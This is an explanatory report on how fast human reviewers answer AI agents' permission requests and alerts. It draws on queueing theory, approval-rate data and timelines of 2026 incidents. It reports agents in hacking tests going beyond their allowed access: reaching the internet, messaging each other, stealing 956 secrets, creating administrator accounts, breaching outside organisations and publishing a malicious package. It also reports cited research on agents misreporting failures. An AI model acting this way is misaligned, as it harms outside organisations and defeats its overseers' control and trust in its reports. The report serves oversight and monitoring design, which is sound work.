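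Pausing is also unsafe when an agent is controlling a live process. Anthropic's sample included agents that traded cryptocurrency or responded to fire emergencies, although the company could not tell which of these were simulations. If a trading agent stops while it still holds the currency, the price keeps moving with nobody watching. Pausing halfway through a change can be just as bad. If an agent moves half of a clinic's appointments to a new system and then stops to ask a question, the staff have two incomplete lists.

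People can often deal with such cases in two steps. Somebody first restores the old website or sells the currency, which may take a minute and little knowledge of the project. Deciding what the agent should do next can then wait like any other question. The first step still costs money, since a shop that goes offline loses sales, so it is better to have the agent ask before it begins any change that it cannot safely leave half done. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their behaviour, including reports that concealed failures, so the software that controls the agent, rather than the agent itself, should confirm that it has stopped.

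An agent that keeps working on a guess while it waits for an answer needs that answer sooner than one that pauses. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer helped at different points in long test tasks. An answer about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through, while one about the inputs kept its value until roughly halfway. After the midpoint, asking gave worse results than never asking. For an hour-long task, this suggests that a person has about six minutes to correct a misunderstanding about the goal. It is a fairly safe inference that pausing would preserve the answer's value, since a paused agent builds nothing more on its wrong guess.

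Wang and colleagues study agents that ask a question and then continue with the parts of the task that do not depend on the answer. In their mathematical model, an agent with such work left should sometimes ask immediately, when an otherwise identical agent with nothing left to do should first search the records for the answer. The first agent can do its remaining work while it waits, whereas searching would delay that work. It can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer before the person gets to the question. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it wastes people's time.

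### Ranking a queue by cost of delay

Queueing theory has a rule for a server who faces several jobs with different costs of delay, known as the c-mu rule, where c stands for cost and mu for the rate of service. Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, credits it to Smith for jobs that are all waiting at the start, and to Cox and Smith for jobs that keep arriving. It multiplies the cost of delay by the rate at which the server finishes such jobs, and the highest result goes first. For a reviewer, this comes to

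priority = loss per minute of waiting ÷ minutes of review

Comparing two requests, A and B, shows why this works. Reviewing A first makes B wait through A's review, and the loss from that wait is B's loss per minute of waiting times A's review time. Reviewing B first makes A wait through B's review, and the loss is A's loss per minute of waiting times B's review time. The first loss is smaller exactly when A's loss per minute of waiting, divided by its review time, is higher than B's, so A should then go first.

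The queue and all the numbers in the next table are invented. One reviewer starts at 9:00 with seven requests, listed in the order they arrived. Her employer's only target is to answer every request within an hour.

| Request | Review time | Loss while it waits | Loss per minute of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report headed "URGENT": all backups finished | 4 min | None | 0 |
| Permission to delete ten years of customer records | 20 min | None | 0 |
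| Which time zone defines a business day? | 2 min | £0.50 a minute | 0.25 |
| Can customers combine a coupon and a loyalty discount? | 5 min | £1 a minute | 0.20 |
| A fix is charging shop customers twice | 10 min | £30 a minute | 3 |
| A reminder system is sending out wrong appointment times | 2 min | £12 a minute | 6 |
| Question about a tax return due at 9:40 | 8 min | None until 9:40, then a £1,500 penalty | 0 until 9:40 |

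With the same target for every request, the oldest is always due first, so she works down the list. She finishes at 9:51, having answered every request within the one-hour target. By then the shop has double-charged customers for 41 minutes, at a cost of £1,230, and the wrong reminders have cost £516. The tax return has missed its deadline, which adds £1,500, and the two idle agents have cost £44. The total loss is £3,290.

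The next table compares this order with three others. Under "most severe first", she handles the deletion request, then the double charges, the tax return, the reminders, the two idle agents and the report.

| Order of review | Answered within 60 minutes | Answered within 30 minutes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they came in | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | £3,290 |
| Most severe first | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | £1,448 |
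| Quickest to review first | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | £992 |
| Highest loss per minute of review first, then the tax return | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | £410 |

All four orders meet the one-hour target, although the worst loses eight times as much as the best. A stricter target would not have reliably separated small losses from large ones either. No order allows more than five of the seven requests to be answered within 30 minutes, and two of the orders reach five, but one of them loses more than twice as much as the other.

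Ranking saves £2,880 compared with working down the list, and all but £18 of that comes from the tax return and the two cases of harm under way. The order would hardly matter in a queue of only idle agents and reports. If she had ranked by loss per minute alone, without dividing by review time, she would have taken the double charges before the reminders and lost £60 more.

### Where the simple ranking falls short

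The c-mu rule alone does not protect the tax return, because the return's loss per minute is zero until 9:40, which ranks it level with the backup report and the deletion request. If she had taken the deletion request first, she would have finished the return at 9:47 and paid the penalty. Van Mieghem's generalised version of the rule lets the cost per minute rise as a job gets older, but it still uses only the current cost. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) points out that it therefore gives priority to jobs with a deadline only after they have missed it. In simulations of normal traffic, serving those jobs earlier reduced the total cost substantially. A reviewer can do much the same by writing down the latest safe time to start, which is 9:32 for the tax return, and leaving some margin.

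The rule also assumes that the reviewer knows the losses, but at first she has only the agent's description or an alert's label. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adapts the ranking to labels that may be wrong by weighting the losses according to how often each label is mistaken. Suppose that only one in ten alerts about double charging is true. The expected loss from such an alert is then £3 a minute, or 0.3 per minute of review, which ranks it barely ahead of the question about time zones. Frequent false alarms can thus make a real emergency rank about as low as an idle agent, so a quick first check of whether the alert is true would help the reviewer a lot.

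The right order can also depend on which other requests are in the queue. Wang and colleagues prove that if only the person can supply the answers and the agents have nothing else to do, the person should start with the request whose delay causes the greatest loss per period. This is the c-mu rule for requests that take equally long to answer. Once agents can also find answers for themselves, no method of scoring each request separately always gives the right order. In one of their examples, agent A loses 4 units for each period of delay and has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, while agent B loses 1 unit and has a 10% chance. The person should answer A first. If they are joined by agent C, which loses half a unit per period and has no chance of finding its answer, the person should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for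 C. The wrong choice increases the loss by 0.6% in the first case and 4% in the second, so the simple ranking does only slightly worse than the best order.

Their simulations also suggest that treating requests one at a time is a tolerable approximation for short queues. Wang and colleagues devised a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask, but only 1.1% lower than that of a version that looked at each task separately. With 48 tasks, the advantage over the separate version grew to about 12%. They then ran language-model agents on purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the person. When searching was expensive, the policy gained nothing over the separate version if the person was always available. If the person was seldom available,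 it cost 11% less on average, but that figure comes from only ten sets of tasks and the results varied widely. All of these findings assume that answers are always correct.

Teams of reviewers need more than a ranking. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) shows that when several servers work at different speeds, fixed priorities that ignore the length of each queue can let the backlog grow indefinitely. Even with one reviewer, a strict ranking may leave the deletion request unanswered for weeks if more pressing ones keep arriving, much as Category 3 patients wait for hours when Category 2 calls occupy the crews. A time limit of a day or two for even the lowest-ranked requests would prevent this with little delay to the urgent ones.

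### Who can stop the clock

Before 2017, a paramedic on a motorbike could stop the response-time clock for a stroke patient who needed an ambulance. A company that measures how fast its staff respond to agents can make the same mistake. Suppose a junior colleague clicks "acknowledged" on the double-charging alert at 9:01 but cannot remove the fix, and the reviewer who can gets to the alert last on her list, at 9:41. The recorded response time is one minute, even though the shop has lost £1,230.

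The clock should therefore stop when a decision by someone with the authority and information to make it has taken effect. An earlier reply should count only if it reduces the loss. If the junior colleague can restore the old version of the website himself, he is like a firefighter with a defibrillator, and his response time is the one to measure.

A quick approval from the right person may not be a real answer either. A reviewer who has approved forty prompts in an hour and approves the next in two seconds has probably not read it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which sorts an agent's actions into those to execute, those to ask about and those to refuse, cites long-standing research that many confirmation prompts lead to "alarm fatigue". A speed target makes this worse, because quick approvals improve the reviewer's figures whether or not she reads the requests. Companies would learn more by recording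 the time to the first reply and the time to a decision separately, since a long gap often means that requests go first to people who cannot settle them.

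## What do the records of AI agents show about where time is lost?

The reviewer with seven requests was a made-up example, but AI developers have published some real records. These include counts of how often people approve their agents' requests. In the summer of 2026, two developers also described incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' systems, giving dates and sometimes times to the minute.

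### How people answer requests for permission

Claude Code's users nearly always say yes when it asks to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

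People supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure is over 40%, according to Cosmic, a software company whose blog summarises Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, as Anthropic found. The Decoder, a news site about AI, gives Anthropic's explanation. New users check each step beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. (Users who last 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.)

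Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it did so in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted in 7.1%. Anthropic reported that the agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks.

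This change in habits makes a fast answer more important, because a user who lets the agent run sees a mistake only after it has begun, when each minute may add to the damage.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and ten of the requests are dangerous. A careful user rejects nine of the ten, plus 21 harmless requests that she would rather handle another way. A user who clicks out of habit rejects one of the ten and 29 others. Both approve 97% of requests, so the approval rate does not distinguish careful review from habitual clicking.

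Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic checker, a model that reviews an action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected six that the checker allowed, so 110 would have got past both.

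Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits with people ceasing to read when prompts keep coming, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. They were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic, which sells the automatic checker, had an interest in the result. Developers guarding their own code would probably catch more than 13.6%, but it seems unlikely that they would catch enough for a 97% approval rate to be a sign of careful review.

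Asking can still be worthwhile when the approval rate is high. If a prompt takes ten seconds to answer, a hundred of them take about 17 minutes, and asking saves time overall if the three rejections together save more than that. Preventing the loss of one customer database would be worth years of answering prompts. The English control rooms' early questions were worth asking even though five in six of the calls they put in the top group were not cardiac arrests.

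Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and contains a real choice, whereas a request to run one command usually has an obvious answer. These rates suggest that developers could drop most requests to approve single commands and lose little, provided that something else catches the rare dangerous command.

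### Four cases by date

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The table's dates for that break-in, and for what the same agents did to OpenAI's own systems, come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. The dates for Anthropic's models come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

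| Case | Agents acted | Somebody noticed | Staff stopped the agents | Those affected were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | From 19 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI agents, OpenAI's own systems | 13 to 19 July | 19 July | From 19 July | Not applicable |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 23 and 24 July | 23 July | 27 July, though one had not been reached by 30 July |
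| OpenAI agents, a US Medicare portal | 18 June | August | No date | 10 September |

The Medicare row is the only one not based on a company's own incident report, so its dates are less certain. The hacking tests ran without some of the safeguards in the companies' public products. They show what can happen when nobody is watching closely, which is not how most people use an agent.

### Months before anyone looked

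Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, and no alert reached anybody. The company began reading its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models had been responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. It found suspicious records that day and immediately stopped all its hacking tests. So 12 to 16 weeks passed between the earliest incidents and the first time a person looked at the records, and the tests stopped less than a day later. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

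An earlier check would probably have prevented some of the harm. The companies had set up the tests wrongly, leaving machines connected to the internet that should have been cut off, and the mistake stayed in place until July. Anybody who had caught the earliest case could have corrected it before later runs. Organisations also cannot change stolen passwords until they know about the theft. Anthropic took another three days to tell them after it had identified all three cases, a short delay compared with the months before it.

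Reading the records would have been feasible. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. If an automatic alarm had caught all six and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the rest, a reviewer would have had about 570 runs to check, which would take 95 hours at ten minutes each.

In one case, though, even a prompt reviewer might have been too late. A model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security system removed it. A reviewer who stepped in after half an hour might have protected about half of those systems, or hardly any if automated scanners had downloaded the package in the first few minutes. Only a check before the model published the package would have protected them reliably.

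### What OpenAI knew before 11 July

The Hugging Face break-in is different because OpenAI had several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted two of them, and OpenAI's own account includes more.

| Date | What staff knew or did | Time left before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which was allowed | Six and a half weeks |
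| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to agents in a hacking test, and advised that the test need not stop | Two weeks |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline | Six days |
| 7 July | Staff restarted the hacking tests | Four days |

People investigated the alert of 27 June but made the wrong decision. On 5 July they acted, but the leaders handling the incident did not know what the messages between agents meant, although another team had seen such messages in May. The tests resumed two days later and led to the break-in. The problem on these dates was not that a request had waited too long for an answer.

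Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI did stop the agents' activity eight days later, repaired what it had found and started again, and a stop in June could have led to the same repair and restart. It would have helped only if somebody had used the time to connect the alert with what the other team had seen. Acting on the May observation might have done more, because OpenAI was still training the model that later drove the break-in, and the company's later analysis suggests that training rewarded some of the behaviour involved. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have".

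From 8 July the agents again had access to the internet, but no alert reached OpenAI's staff until 19 July. By then the agents had finished their intrusion at Hugging Face, which had detected it independently and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI called Hugging Face on 20 July and told it who was responsible, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI asked about. A faster response to the 19 July alert could not have undone any of this.

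### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The only case where a delay of hours after an alert clearly mattered happened inside OpenAI. Its monitoring software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security software. At 15:59 they took full control of a machine in the company's cloud, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account, which staff deleted early the next morning.

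If staff had paused the right tests within 30 minutes of the alert, they would have prevented all three. But they did not yet know which tests to pause, because the alert concerned unusual use of internal accounts and they linked it to the hacking tests only later. OpenAI's timeline does not show when a person first opened the alert, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was waiting and how much was investigation. Pausing every hacking test at 12:30 while they investigated would have meant losing a few hours of testing. Over-triage does little harm when the response is a pause, whereas an ambulance sent needlessly is unavailable to other patients.

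In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to learn of the incident, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. The second delay is hard to excuse as a problem of detection. The dates don't show whether it did any harm, which depends on what the agents had done to the portal and whether officials could have limited the consequences.

None of the agents in these cases was waiting for a person's answer, but queues may still do harm. An agent that waits three hours for permission produces a late report, and no company publishes a technical account of a late report. The incident record is therefore biased towards agents that acted without asking, just as hospital records leave out patients who died at home before the ambulance came. Supervised agents were idle for around 80% of their sessions in Anthropic's internal study. This idle time is probably a much more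 common loss than incidents, but a much smaller one each time.

### When developers say they check

Since the summer both companies have described how soon they review what agents do.

| Check | What it covers | When it happens | Stated time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode in Claude Code | Commands and other actions that could do harm | Before the action | None needed, since the action waits |
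| OpenAI's auto-review in Codex | Actions that need extra permission | Before the action | None needed |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own research | Training and tests of its most capable models when they use tools | After the monitor flags something | Notify staff within 30 minutes; for the most severe alerts, pause within 30 minutes of paging them unless the alert is proved false |
| Anthropic's review of hacking tests | Records of the test runs | Afterwards, with more continuous monitoring promised | None given in its July account |

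Auto mode became the default for most individual and team customers in August. Users get far fewer questions, because when the checker blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route itself or asks the user about that one action. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and if nobody is there to ask, the program ends. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to put the same report on a public website instead. The checker blocked this and asked the user, so no time was lost to detection.

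The checker also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through about nine (17%) of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule resembles an ambulance target but has a better default. When a dispatcher missed the eight-minute target, nothing further followed. At OpenAI, staff who are still unsure after 30 minutes are expected to pause the agents. The company is also working on tools that would end a test if the people it pages don't respond. The rule would have changed the decision of 27 June if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. Staff had established that the activity was real, and under the new rule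 they would have been expected to stop rather than left to decide for themselves.

Staff can meet the rule's time limit by deciding too quickly that an alert is false. If notifying staff took the full 30 minutes and the review took another 30, an hour would pass, which is how long the booby-trapped package was online. The rule also applies only once the monitor flags something. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company already knew about the incident when it improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, and how well they would spot a different kind is unknown. If the claim is right, it would hardly have mattered to Hugging Face whether staff took 30 minutes or five hours to respond, as long as they then stopped the agents.

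### A study of reviewers' speed

None of these figures measures how outcomes vary with the time a person takes to answer. Anthropic reported whether its testers approved the dangerous command, but not how long they looked at it. The research on questions asked at different points in a task comes closer. It found that an answer about the goal loses its value early in the task, but it measured the agent's progress, not a reviewer's delay. The 30-minute limit is therefore a judgement, as was the four-minute limit on assessing 999 calls.

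Comparing fast and slow answers in a company's records would be confounded by urgency, as the ambulance studies were, because reviewers open the most alarming requests first. Researchers could avoid this by delaying answers at random, which no ethics committee would allow with ambulances. When an agent has stopped safely and nothing depends on it until the next day, a computer could hold its request for a random time, such as zero, ten or sixty minutes, before showing it to a reviewer. The researchers would then record how long the task took, whether the owner had to have it redone, and whether the reviewer's decision was right. If 10% of tasks had to be redone after an immediate answer and 11% after an hour's wait, about 15,000 requests in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times in five. For comparison, Anthropic's study of autonomy drew on millions of interactions.

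Researchers could study harm that is already under way by staging emergencies in a sealed copy of a company's systems, since nobody should randomly delay the answer to a real agent that is charging customers twice. They could vary at random how many other requests the reviewer has waiting, so that the delay would be unrelated to how serious the emergency is. A longer queue would also tire and distract the reviewer, so the result would combine the harm of being busy with the harm of being late, as in the study of ambulance crews off sick. Setting different time limits for reviewers with equally long queues would help to separate the two, and would show how many more wrong decisions people make when they hurry.

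Companies could learn a good deal without any experiment by recording five timestamps for every alert: when the agent acted, when the software flagged it, when a person opened the alert, when that person decided what to do, and when the decision took effect. OpenAI has published most of these for 19 July, but not when a person opened the alert, which would show whether the 956 secrets were taken while the alert was unread or while somebody was already working on it.
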